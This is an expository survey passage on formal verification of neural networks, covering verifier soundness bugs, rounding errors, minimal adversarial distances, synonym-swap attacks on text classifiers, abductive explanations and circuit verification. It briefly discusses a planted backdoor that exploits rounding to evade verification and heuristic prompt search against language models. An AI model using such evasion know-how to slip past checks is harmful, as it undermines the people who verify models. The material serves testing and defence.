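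Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark they built to expose such errors. They trained 26 small networks, each with ten properties that they deliberately made false and ten ordinary ones, so that developers could not assume that every property was false. For each false property, they chose an input in advance and trained the network to mislabel it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network resist attacks elsewhere. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample that an attack found, which left 206 of the original 260.

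Three verifiers "proved" some of these false properties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each proved all ten false properties of two networks with average pooling when they split on neurons. The 2023 version of Marabou proved all ten for a network with tanh activations and 19 of 20 for two vision transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, but neither supported the transformers.

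The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library they use to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small block of values with its average. The library computed bounds as if the step from one block to the next always equaled the block's width, and it silently returned invalid bounds when the two differed. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a result is correct if they share code. In Marabou's case, the developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

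The competition has used a version of SoundnessBench in which every property is false, so any "proved" answer probably indicates a bug.

### Remedies and their costs

One way to account for rounding is to include it in the bounds. If a program adds n terms in any order, its rounding error is at most about

n·δ·(|t₁| + |t₂| + … + |tₙ|)

where δ is 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−53 in double precision. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.006 in single precision. A verifier can widen each neuron's bounds by this amount and also round its own lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For the neuron with the huge weights, the possible error in double precision is about 12, so the verifier could no longer rule out an output of either 0 or 1, and the backdoor could not slip through.

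The wider bounds make more neurons unstable, so the verifier may have to split more often or leave more queries unresolved. The formula also covers only changes in the order of addition. Jia and Rinard note that Winograd convolution or a lower-precision chip could invalidate the guarantee, and they recommend stating which implementations a verifier's proofs cover. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, but the leading verifiers get their speed from GPUs.

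An idea that takes less computation is to verify a network for input changes of up to 0.1 and claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than the margin. Solving the MILP with exact fractions would remove the solver's own rounding errors, but it would probably be slow. The verifier would also have to compute its neuron bounds exactly, and the result would apply only to a program that runs the network in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that does this.

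Another option is to change the network so that the deployed arithmetic matches the proof. Quantised networks restrict weights and neuron outputs to evenly spaced values. If every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error is at most 0.004, the correct sum behind a computed value of 0.1237 must be 0.12. Rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error, so every machine gets the same answer.

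Binarised networks are an extreme case, with weights or neuron outputs limited to −1 and 1. Existing verifiers for them are sound and complete, but the networks can be less accurate. The 2025 competition included three binarised networks for recognising German traffic signs. The one with only binary parameters was 81.5% accurate, while the two that also had some real-valued ones reached 95.3% and 96.5%. The fully binary network also took smaller images as input, which may explain part of the difference.

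Verifiers can also output proofs for an independent checker, as SAT solvers do. In branch and bound, each closed case has linear constraints that contradict each other, and the proof is a list of multipliers for those constraints. In the two-neuron network, take the case where both neurons are on, so y = 2·x1, and suppose y ≥ 2.5. Multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2, and combining this with y ≥ 2.5 gives the contradiction 2.5 ≤ 2. A checker can confirm this with exact fractions. It must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the constraints correctly describe the network.

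The main drawback of these proofs is their size, because every closed case needs its own list of multipliers. A search with a million closed cases and 10,000 multipliers per case would produce ten billion numbers, or about 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A tighter relaxation that closes cases earlier also shortens the proof.

A checked proof protects against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it covers rounding in the deployed network only if the constraints include it. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2024 that proof production was tied to one verifier and could not be used to check most others. NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own way to generate and check proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for every "unsatisfiable" answer as a longer-term goal for the competition.

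## Finding the smallest change that fools a model

The verifiers in the previous sections check whether any change of at most ε can alter the network's output, so the result depends on the ε that the user picked. Researchers can instead look for the smallest change that alters the output. The size of that change, called the minimal adversarial distance, lets them compare networks and measure how close an attack comes to the best possible one.

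For an input x₀ that the network labels c, the problem is

minimise d(x, x₀), where the network gives x a label other than c

The function d measures the size of the change, often as the largest change to any single input value (the L∞ distance) or the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 distance). If a proof shows that every input within some distance of the original keeps the same label, that distance is a lower bound on the smallest change that fools the model. The distance to any input that gets a different label is an upper bound.

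### One input, three numbers

Suppose the two-neuron network from the first section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), labels an input "positive" if y is at least 1. At (1, 0), y is 2, so the label is positive. The problem is to find the smallest change to this input that flips the label, measured by the larger of the changes to x1 and x2.

Interval bounds give a lower bound on the smallest change that flips the label. If neither input moves by more than r, then x1 is at least 1 − r and x2 lies between −r and r. Both sums are then at least 1 − 2r, so y is at least 2(1 − 2r), which is at least 1 when r is at most 0.25. This proves that no change of up to 0.25 flips the label, but it doesn't show that any larger change does.

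A simple local search might lower x1 in steps of 0.2. It passes (0.6, 0), where y = 1.2, and stops at (0.4, 0), where y = 0.8. This proves that a change of 0.6 is enough, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

The exact threshold is 0.5. For any r up to 0.5, neither sum can be negative, so both neurons are on and y equals 2·x1. This is at least 2(1 − r), and therefore at least 1. The label flips just beyond 0.5, since y is 0.998 at (0.499, 0). The interval method found only half of this distance because it treats the two neurons as independent.

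### Closing the gap with an exact solver

A complete verifier can narrow the range between 0.25 and 0.6 by binary search. It first tests the midpoint, 0.425, and proves that no change of that size fools the model. It then tests 0.5125 and finds a counterexample, which leaves a range from 0.425 to 0.5125. Each completed query halves the range, so nine reduce it to less than 0.001. If a query times out, neither bound moves.

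Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) speed up this search in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* by reusing what the verifier learned from earlier queries. For example, if no counterexample within a distance of 0.2 has neurons 3 and 7 both on, then none within 0.1 does either, because every perturbation within 0.1 is also within 0.2. They tried to find the minimal distance to within 0.001 for 1,000 images of digits, on a network with two layers of 256 neurons. Within the time limit, the Marabou verifier solved 160 images without reuse and 185 with it, leaving more than 80% unsolved in both cases.

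A MILP solver can also minimise the distance directly. The program adds a variable t, requires every input value to stay within t of its original value, requires some other label to score at least as high as the original one, and minimises t. If the user stops the solver early, the minimal distance lies between the solver's lower bound and the smallest distance it has found.

Queries are hardest near the threshold where the answer changes from "robust" to "not robust". *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a search from both sides of this threshold in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour per query. Many queries timed out, particularly those near the threshold.

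Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use this difficulty to test verifiers. They use a MILP solver to compute the minimal distance (the size of the smallest change that fools the network), then ask verifiers to prove that no change within a slightly smaller distance fools it. With ten minutes per query, NeuralSAT gave the right answer on 27 of 31 queries and α,β-CROWN on 19. At 99.9% of the minimal distance, several verifiers wrongly reported a counterexample, mostly because of numerical tolerances. Queries just above the minimal distance exposed a bug that made a popular verifier issue false proofs. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

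### How close attacks come to the true minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses gradient descent to look for small changes. Their digit classifier had about 20,000 weights and three layers of 24 neurons. They tried to turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits, for 90 searches per setting. Each search started from the attack's result and ran until the range containing the smallest successful change was narrower than 0.001.

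| Training | Distance measured | Searches finished | Attack (mean distance) | Proved minimum (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | largest pixel change | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Normal | sum of pixel changes | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarial | largest pixel change | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarial | sum of pixel changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The averages include only searches that finished. When size was measured by the largest change to any pixel, the true minimum averaged about 12% below the attack's result. In many cases it was 30% or 40% lower, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.

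The exact distances also showed that adversarial training had worked. For the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both the original and the adversarially trained network, the mean minimal distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. An attack alone could not have proved this, since a larger distance might only mean that the attack had become less effective. In 7 of the 35 cases, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool, with a minimal distance about 13% smaller on average.

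Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They used more than 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine small networks per dataset, each with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each image, they tried six attacks and random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example. They then computed the true minimum distance with MIPVerify, the MILP verifier from the section on image classifiers.

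The combined attacks overestimated the minimal distance by an average of 4.1% on the digits and 2.2% on the photographs. A faster version of the attacks did about as well and took roughly eight hours on one desktop computer, compared with about 45,000 core-hours for the main experiment. The error was consistent enough that a linear correction predicted the true distance well.

These averages leave out the images for which MIPVerify did not prove a minimum, about 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs. The attacks may do worse on these images, but measuring how much worse requires the exact minimum. The networks were also weak, labelling at most 56% of the photographs correctly even with normal training.

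Marro and Lombardi also propose a defence that is weaker when the distance is only approximated. Before accepting an input, their system searches for an adversarial example within ε of it and flags the input if it finds one. Suppose an attacker changes the label a model gives an image by moving the image at most ε. The original image is then within ε of the altered one and has a different label, so an exact search always flags the altered image. A heuristic search may miss the original and let the altered image through, though any input it does flag is within ε of one with a different label.

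### E-Globe: bounding the worst case from both sides

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, fix the permitted distance and bound the worst-case margin, the smallest lead the original label can have over a rival within that distance. The minimal adversarial distance is larger than the permitted distance if the margin's lower bound is positive, and at most that distance if the upper bound is negative.

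In the two-neuron network, let the margin be y − 1 and the permitted change 0.3. Interval bounds show only that the margin is at least −0.2, which doesn't establish whether a permitted change can fool the network. Running the network on (0.7, 0) shows that the worst-case margin is at most 0.4, which is its exact value. A tool that tightens both bounds can detect that most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower one.

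E-Globe gets its lower bounds from β-CROWN. For upper bounds, it writes each unstable neuron's incoming sum as z = p − q, with p, q ≥ 0 and p·q = 0. At least one of p and q must then be zero, so p is exactly ReLU(z). For example, z = 3 gives p = 3 and q = 0, while z = −2 gives p = 0 and q = 2. A nonlinear solver searches for the lowest margin under these constraints. The solver may stop at a local minimum, but every solution corresponds to a real input, so that input's margin is a valid upper bound.

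Li and colleagues tested E-Globe's upper bounds on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. When pixels could change by up to 0.03, the bounds were on average within 0.003 of the best value, compared with 0.204 for projected gradient descent. Projected gradient descent took about 0.002 seconds per image, while E-Globe usually needed up to 30 seconds. An exact MILP often hit its 2,500-second limit, and was typically about a hundred times slower than E-Globe's upper bound when a query had more than 120 binary variables.

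The full method alternates between the two bounds and splits neurons until the gap between them is below a chosen tolerance. Li and colleagues demonstrate this mainly on one hard image, and the speed-up over MILP depends strongly on the tolerance. They classify the method as incomplete because the final range can still contain zero.

The paper's printed algorithm also combines the lower bounds of two cases incorrectly. It takes the larger bound, but that bound holds for only one of the cases. If the bounds are −1 and 3, the margin could be −1, so only the smaller bound is valid for both. The paper's text refers to all remaining cases, which suggests that the mistake may be only in the printed formula.

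### Counting changed pixels

Some distances count how many pixels change instead of measuring how much they change. If no change to five pixels flips a label and some change to six does, the minimum is six. The number of combinations makes this minimum hard to find, since a 28-by-28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking every set of five pixels one by one. A CROWN-style bound is a linear function of the pixels, so the worst five to change are the five that can lower the bound most. If the bound is still too loose, FocusBranch splits the problem by which pixels change. It passes a case to a MILP solver only when all five positions are fixed and the bound still fails. At five pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate queries on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for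 the strongest earlier tool.

### The fewest synonyms that flip a text classifier

Words can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixels can, so a natural measure of a change to text is the number of words replaced. *Robustness Evaluation of Text Classification Models Using Mathematical Optimization* (Tomonari, Nishino and Yamamoto, 2022) finds the smallest number of synonym swaps that changes a classifier's answer.

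Their example is the sentence "this movie is good", where "film" may replace "movie", and "nice" or "great" may replace "good". Each option has a variable b that is 1 if the sentence uses that word and 0 otherwise. The program is:

- Minimise b_film + b_nice + b_great, the number of swaps.
- b_movie + b_film = 1 and b_good + b_nice + b_great = 1, so each position has exactly one word.
- The vector for the second position is b_movie·v_movie + b_film·v_film, where each v is the list of numbers that represents a word in the network. The fourth position works the same way.
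- The network's "negative" score for these vectors must exceed its "positive" score.

The program encodes the network with the same big-M constraints used for an image classifier. This sentence has only six versions, but a review with 100 replaceable words and one synonym for each has 2^100 versions.

Tomonari and colleagues tested 500 sentences from SST2, a set of film-review excerpts averaging nine words, and 1,000 IMDb reviews averaging 159 words. Gurobi took at most a few seconds per text. The classifier was very small, with 64 ReLUs and two numbers to represent each word.

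On the ordinary classifier, the minimum number of swaps averaged 1.99 for SST2 and 4.81 for IMDb. TextFooler, a heuristic attack using the same synonym lists, needed more. For example, it changed the label of "it's a charming and often affecting journey" with four swaps, while the solver needed three. But both methods left 28% of SST2 sentences correctly classified. TextFooler was therefore as good at detecting whether a failure existed in these sentences, but the solver also proved that the remaining 28% had none and that its swap counts were minimal.

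Both proofs depend on the synonym lists. A word is listed if its vector is similar enough to the original word's, it is the same part of speech, and a separate model rates the sentence with that one word changed as close in meaning. The researchers did not repeat these checks for combinations of swaps, because each replacement changes the context for the others. In the example, the solver changes "charming" to "ravishing", "often" to "normally" and "affecting" to "influenced". These swaps hardly preserve the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters gave the solver's IMDb texts an average of 2.37 for similarity of meaning, compared with 2.16 for TextFooler's.

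The reported minimum number of swaps can therefore be too high or too low for English as a whole. It may be too high if the synonym list lacks a word that would have allowed fewer swaps, or too low if the list includes a poor synonym.

### Why exact search stops at language models

A tester may want to search over a language model's whole prompts instead of a few synonyms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. A program written like the synonym program would need two million binary variables just to choose the tokens. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a general form of this search, which assumes nothing about the model's architecture, is NP-hard.

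The number of prompts doesn't by itself rule out an exact answer. Reluplex settled most of the ACAS Xu queries despite a similar number of possible neuron states, because it could discard huge groups of them at once. Solvers lack bounds tight enough to do the same for prompts. Replacing one token changes its whole vector, and a relaxation that covers all 100,000 choices also covers all the vectors between them. The attention layers then multiply these loosely bounded quantities, a step that already makes tiny vision transformers hard to verify.

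Researchers therefore turned to heuristic search, which proposes prompts, scores the model's responses and keeps the more promising candidates. A failure found this way is as valid as any other counterexample, provided it is checked with the same model and settings. But heuristic search provides no lower bound, so it can't prove that no failure exists, or that a failure with eight changed words is the smallest.

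## Explaining a decision by the inputs that suffice for it

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that approves a loan based on the applicant's income, employment, loan history and age. If the applicant has a job and a good loan history, the network approves the loan whatever the income and age. Employment and loan history therefore explain the decision, and a solver can prove that they suffice for it.

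Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, used solvers to compute such explanations for neural networks. Take an input v that the network labels c, and a permitted range for each feature (each separate input value). A set X of features is sufficient if

the network labels x′ as c, for every permitted x′ that agrees with v on X

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any one of them is removed. Checking whether a set X is sufficient is an ordinary verification query, in which the solver fixes the values of the features in X, lets the others vary over their ranges, and looks for an input with a different label.

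### Why feature scores can mislead

Most explanation tools give each feature a score instead. SHAP, one of the most popular, estimates each feature's Shapley value. This is the change in the model's expected output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. A high score doesn't guarantee that the feature helps settle the decision.

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, tested SHAP on small digit classifiers in which some pixels have only zero-weight connections to the hidden layer. Those pixels cannot affect the output, but SHAP still scored many of them above the researchers' threshold for relevance. With 10,000 samples, 57% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no effect on the network. With a million samples, the figure was 37%. An abductive explanation never includes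 such a pixel, because letting its value vary cannot change the label.

More samples reduce this error, but even exact Shapley values can mislead. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can score zero while an irrelevant one does not. This can happen in a model with just two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 1 whenever a = 1. When a = 0, it outputs 0 if b = 1 and 4 if b = 0.

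When a = 1 and b = 1, the output is 1, and a = 1 alone guarantees it. The expected output is 1.5 when neither input is known, 1 when only a is known, 0.5 when only b is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning a lowers the expectation by 0.5 if a comes first and raises it by 0.5 if a comes second, so a's score, the average of the two changes, is 0. Learning b lowers the expectation by 1 if b comes first and doesn't change it if b comes second, so b's score is −0.5.

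This example relies on an output of 4, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in true/false functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a small decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute score is irrelevant.

The scores are still correct as averages, since b affects the output when a = 0. But a user would be wrong to read them as a list of the inputs that determined this decision.

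### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is to remove features one at a time:

1. Fix every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature. Ask the solver for an input that has a different label but agrees with the original on every feature that is still fixed.
3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Do the same for each of the other features. Those still fixed at the end form the explanation.

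This takes one solver call per feature, so 13 calls for a medical record with 13 entries and 784 for a 28-by-28 image. One test per feature is enough, because if the solver finds a counterexample when it tries to free a feature, that counterexample still works after more features are freed.

Each feature in the explanation therefore comes with a counterexample, and the claim that the whole set suffices depends on the solver's "unsatisfiable" answers. If a query times out, the algorithm can keep the feature, and the result is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

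The order of the tests can change the result. Suppose a model outputs "a or (b and c)" and all three inputs are true. If the algorithm frees a first, it has to keep b and c. If it starts with b and c, it frees both and keeps only a. Both {b, c} and {a} are abductive explanations, because removing any feature from either would make it insufficient, but {a} is the smallest. A heuristic score can help choose the order. A bad score may lead to a larger explanation, but the explanation will still be sufficient.

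Finding the smallest explanation is harder. To find a subset-minimal one, the algorithm must answer n questions, each coNP-complete for ReLU networks because confirming that no counterexample exists is the negation of an NP-complete question. Deciding whether some set of at most k features suffices is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks with true/false inputs. Such a problem requires deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, and most researchers believe it is harder than any problem in NP.

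Ignatiev and colleagues suggest using hitting sets to compute smallest explanations. Every counterexample changes some group of features, and any sufficient set must fix at least one feature in that group. The solver picks the smallest set that includes a feature from each group found so far, then checks whether it suffices. If it does, it is the smallest explanation; otherwise, the check produces a new counterexample and the search continues, possibly for exponentially many rounds. Ignatiev and colleagues consider subset-minimal explanations more relevant in practice because this search can take so long.

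### The two-neuron network again

The two-neuron network from the first section computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where both inputs range from −1 to 1. As in the previous section, the label is "positive" if y is at least 1. At (1, 0), y is 2.

Suppose the algorithm frees x2 first. With x1 fixed at 1, the two sums are 1 + x2 and 1 − x2. Neither can be negative, so y is 2 for every permitted x2, and an exact solver proves that the label cannot change. Freeing x1 as well would allow the input (−1, 0), where y is 0, so x1 has to stay fixed. The resulting explanation is {x1}, which is also the smallest one.

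Interval bounds give a worse answer. With x1 = 1, they place each sum between 0 and 2, and therefore y between 0 and 4. Because this range includes values below 1, the algorithm keeps x2. It also keeps x1 and returns {x1, x2}, which is sufficient but not minimal. In general, a sound but incomplete verifier may keep a feature unnecessarily but never frees one that is needed.

The failed interval check can still help an exact solver. It shows that both neurons are always on, so the solver can immediately prove that y = 2 with a linear program.

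### Faster MILP explanations for small networks

The program in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) first tries to free each feature with interval bounds. If that fails, it uses the bounds to remove binary variables and then calls a MILP solver. It produces the same explanations as the original MILP method, and free features may take any value in their range.

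The mean time per explanation fell from 19 seconds to 2 on a set of 64-pixel digit images, using a network with six layers of 12 neurons. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, it fell from about 459 seconds to 126 with six layers of 8 neurons, but rose from 73 seconds to 122 with four layers of 8. The solver accounted for almost none of the remaining time, most of which presumably went to computing bounds and rewriting constraints.

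Queiroz and colleagues instead halve the ranges of up to three features and check each resulting piece separately. A feature can stay free exactly when no piece contains a counterexample. Smaller ranges make more neurons stable, but each cut doubles the number of pieces. They tested networks with 16 neurons per layer on five tabular datasets with 9 to 25 features. With four hidden layers, three cuts reduced the total time by 40% on a heart-disease dataset and 37% on an Australian dataset with 14 features, but increased it by 35% on a hepatitis dataset. With two hidden layers, cutting increased the time for every dataset.

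A 40% saving is small compared with the time that extra layers add. Without any cuts, the total time for the heart-disease dataset rose from 10 seconds with two hidden layers to 70 with three and 3,318 with four. Adding two layers of 16 neurons therefore made the explanations take more than 300 times as long.

### VeriX, VeriX+ and FAME

For images, researchers usually restrict how much the free pixels may change. VeriX, which Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett introduced in 2023, lets each free pixel change by at most ε and uses the Marabou verifier for its queries. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free half of the remaining pixels with one query and splits the group further only if that fails. This takes fewer queries than testing the pixels one by one in the same order and gives the same explanation.

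A program can't simply test all the pixels in parallel and free every one that passes. If a model outputs "a or b" and both are true, either input can be free on its own, but not both together. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, get around this with CROWN's linear bounds. For each rival label i, the bound gives a budget Bᵢ, the amount by which the rival's score can safely rise relative to the right label's, and a cost cᵢⱼ, the most that freeing pixel j can add to that rise. A set A of pixels can be free together if, for every rival label i,

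sum of cᵢⱼ over all pixels j in A ≤ Bᵢ

Freeing as many pixels as possible is then a knapsack problem. A MILP solver can find the largest set, but a greedy rule that picks the pixel with the lowest relative weight in the knapsack came within nine pixels of that optimum on average and ran about ten times faster. FAME then recomputes the bounds with limits on how many more pixels may change at once, which often lets it free more. Because FAME relies on relaxed bounds, its explanations are sufficient but not necessarily minimal. An optional last step runs VeriX+ on the remaining pixels to make the explanation minimal.

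Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on digits with ε = 0.05 and on traffic signs with ε = 0.01. The fully connected networks have just two hidden layers of ten neurons. The table gives the mean number of features in an explanation and the mean time to compute it.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME without the exact step | FAME with the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 13.9 s | 225, 8.8 s | 224, 13.7 s |
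| Digits, convolutional | 160, 56.7 s | 122, 5.6 s | 114, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313, 56.2 s | 333, 5.3 s | 333, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338, 185 s | 322, 7.4 s | 322, 138 s |

On three of the four networks, FAME's explanations were smaller than those of VeriX+ even before the exact step, although only VeriX+ guarantees that no single pixel is redundant. A minimal explanation is therefore not necessarily small. Proving minimality can also take most of the running time. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, the exact step raised the time from 7 seconds to 138 and removed no pixels on average.

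The largest network in these experiments is ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier with five convolutional layers and two linear ones. VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory on it. With ε = 2/255, a single round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed an average of 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. Boumazouza and colleagues report a lower average, 241, for the complete procedure, although its extra steps should only free more pixels. By either figure, the explanation keeps more than half of the image, and nobody knows how many of those pixels a minimal explanation would need.

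### Objections and replies

An explanation with hundreds of pixels is hard to read, and explanations can be long for other kinds of input too. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) found that abductive explanations for a heart-attack risk model kept about eight of its 13 features. Searching for the smallest explanation may help, but only if a small one exists. If the network needs 200 pixels to settle its decision, a list of ten would be easier to read but not sufficient. The long list at least shows that the decision doesn't depend on a few inputs alone.

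The ranges of the free features may also be unrealistic. If every pixel can take any value, the search includes images of pure noise, and a pixel may end up in the explanation only because of an image that no camera would produce. A small ε avoids this, but the explanation then guarantees much less. With ε = 0.05, it does not cover a free pixel changing from black to white. If ε is so small that the network is robust to every permitted change, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation is useless. For tabular data, users can rule out impossible cases with extra constraints, such as requiring that years worked not exceed age. Constraints that describe realistic photographs are much harder to write.

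Fixing features at exact values also makes an explanation narrow. Rocha Filho and colleagues point out that a rule for patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old is less informative than one for heights from 175 to 185 cm and ages from 50 to 60. Their methods use optimisation to widen each value into a range. In the two-neuron example, "x1 = 1" can become "x1 is at least 0.5", which still guarantees a positive label for every x2. With several features, widening one range can leave little room to widen the others, so their second method limits the first expansions. Its explanations covered up to 73% more cases on average than those of the first method, but took 56% more computing time.

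An explanation that gives a range for each feature treats the features separately, but heart-attack risk may depend on age and cholesterol in combination. Labbaf and colleagues instead produce a formula that can relate several features. They start from the solver's proof that the model can't give the original input another label, then extract a broader condition under which the proof still holds. For the heart-attack model, this took one solver call instead of 13, but the average formula had 51 constraints.

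Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this approach to networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons. Their program can fix neurons in the on or off state they have for the original input and add those states to the explanation as conditions. Fixing the states removes case splits. In the two-neuron network, both neurons are on at (1, 0), and y = 2·x1 as long as they stay on. The explanation becomes "x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≥ 0.5". It covers a region instead of a line, but misses some positive inputs, such as (0.6, 0.9). The formulas for real networks can take up megabytes, so users need further tools to visualise them.

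Pixels are also poor units of explanation because people recognise a digit by its strokes, and a scattered set of pixels may not match any stroke. The deletion algorithm works equally well on groups of pixels. Dividing a digit image into four-by-four blocks would reduce the queries from 784 to 49 and make the result easier to read, but one essential pixel would force the algorithm to keep its whole block. Blocks may not match strokes either, and finding the strokes automatically would require another model, whose mistakes the proof would not cover. Other researchers explain a network's behaviour by its internal components instead of its inputs.

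## Proving that a circuit inside a network explains its behaviour

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim accounts for one of its behaviours, such as recognising a stop sign or closing a quotation mark. The components may be neurons, image filters, attention heads or the connections between them. If the claim is right, anyone who wants to understand the behaviour can ignore the rest of the network.

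Researchers usually look for circuits by patching. They run the network on some examples, replace one component's output with another value, and see how much the final output changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on a different input. They discard components that make little difference. To test the circuit that remains, they patch everything outside it at once and compare the result with the full network's output.

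### Agreement on samples and agreement over a region

In the two-neuron network from the first section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Suppose someone claims that the first neuron alone explains the output near (0.5, 0.5), and patches the second neuron to zero. The resulting circuit and the full network both output 1 at (0.5, 0.5). They agree wherever x1 is at most x2, because the second neuron outputs 0 there. But at (0.6, 0.4) the network outputs 1.2 and the circuit outputs 1. A test set with no inputs where x1 exceeds x2 would miss this difference.

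Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the test set with a region. They call a circuit input-robust if

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ, for every input z in the region

where δ is a tolerance that the user picks. In the example, the difference is ReLU(x1 − x2), which is at most 2ε if each input may move by ε. With δ = 0.1, the circuit is input-robust for ε = 0.05 but not for ε = 0.1.

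The choice of patch can also affect the result. A circuit is patching-robust if, on a fixed input, its output stays within δ of the network's whenever the components outside the circuit are set to values they take together on some input in the region. In the example, the second neuron's output ranges from 0 to 2ε, so the answers for the two values of ε are the same as before.

### One query for the network and its circuit

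Verifiers normally take one network, but these properties involve two. Hadad and colleagues therefore use what they call a siamese encoding, which places a copy of the circuit beside the full network and connects both to the same input. This forms a single network with two sets of outputs, and the specification limits the difference between them.

The shared input makes the proof tighter. For ε = 0.1, both the network and the circuit have outputs between 0.8 and 1.2, so verifying them separately proves only that they differ by at most 0.4. A joint query proves the true limit of 0.2, because both contain the same first neuron, which cancels in the difference between their outputs.

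For patching robustness, the two copies have separate inputs. The circuit receives the original input, and the full network receives any input in the region. Extra connections copy the values of components outside the circuit from the full network into the circuit. Checking both properties together takes three copies, so these queries can be much larger than an ordinary query about the same network.

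### Four grades of minimality

The whole network always agrees with itself, so a circuit is informative only if it is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality using a network with two true/false inputs and six components:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

XOR outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network takes the XOR of all six components, and the equal pairs cancel, leaving x2. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x2 for all four possible inputs.

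| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Queries for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks it | all six | about log₂ n, by binary search |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | up to n(n + 1)/2, in repeated passes |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 | n, in one pass, under an extra condition |
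| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit is smaller | v1 | exponentially many in the worst case |

The circuit v1 to v5 is locally minimal, because removing any one of its five components breaks it, although the paper presents it as only quasi-minimal. A correct example is the circuit of all six components, which is only quasi-minimal because v6 can be removed without any effect.

The single pass tries to remove each component once, like the deletion algorithm for input features. One pass is enough for features, but in a circuit, a component that looks necessary may become removable later. For example, in a circuit with components v1, v2 and v3, removing v2 alone may break the circuit, while removing both v2 and v3 leaves v1, which is faithful. One pass guarantees a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it.

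Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds for circuits that must pass both robustness checks at once, provided that the patching region contains the input region and that any values components can reach separately can also occur together. The two-neuron network violates the last condition because each neuron can reach 2, but they never do so at the same input. Trained networks probably violate it often, and the guarantee of subset-minimality does not apply when they do.

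The search for the smallest circuit uses hitting sets, as the search for the smallest explanation did. Here each group consists of components whose joint removal breaks the network. If faithfulness is monotonic, the size of the smallest set with a member from every group found so far is a lower bound on circuit size. Hadad and colleagues computed this bound for 50 digit images, using groups of up to three neurons. None of their circuits was smaller than the bound, and some matched it.

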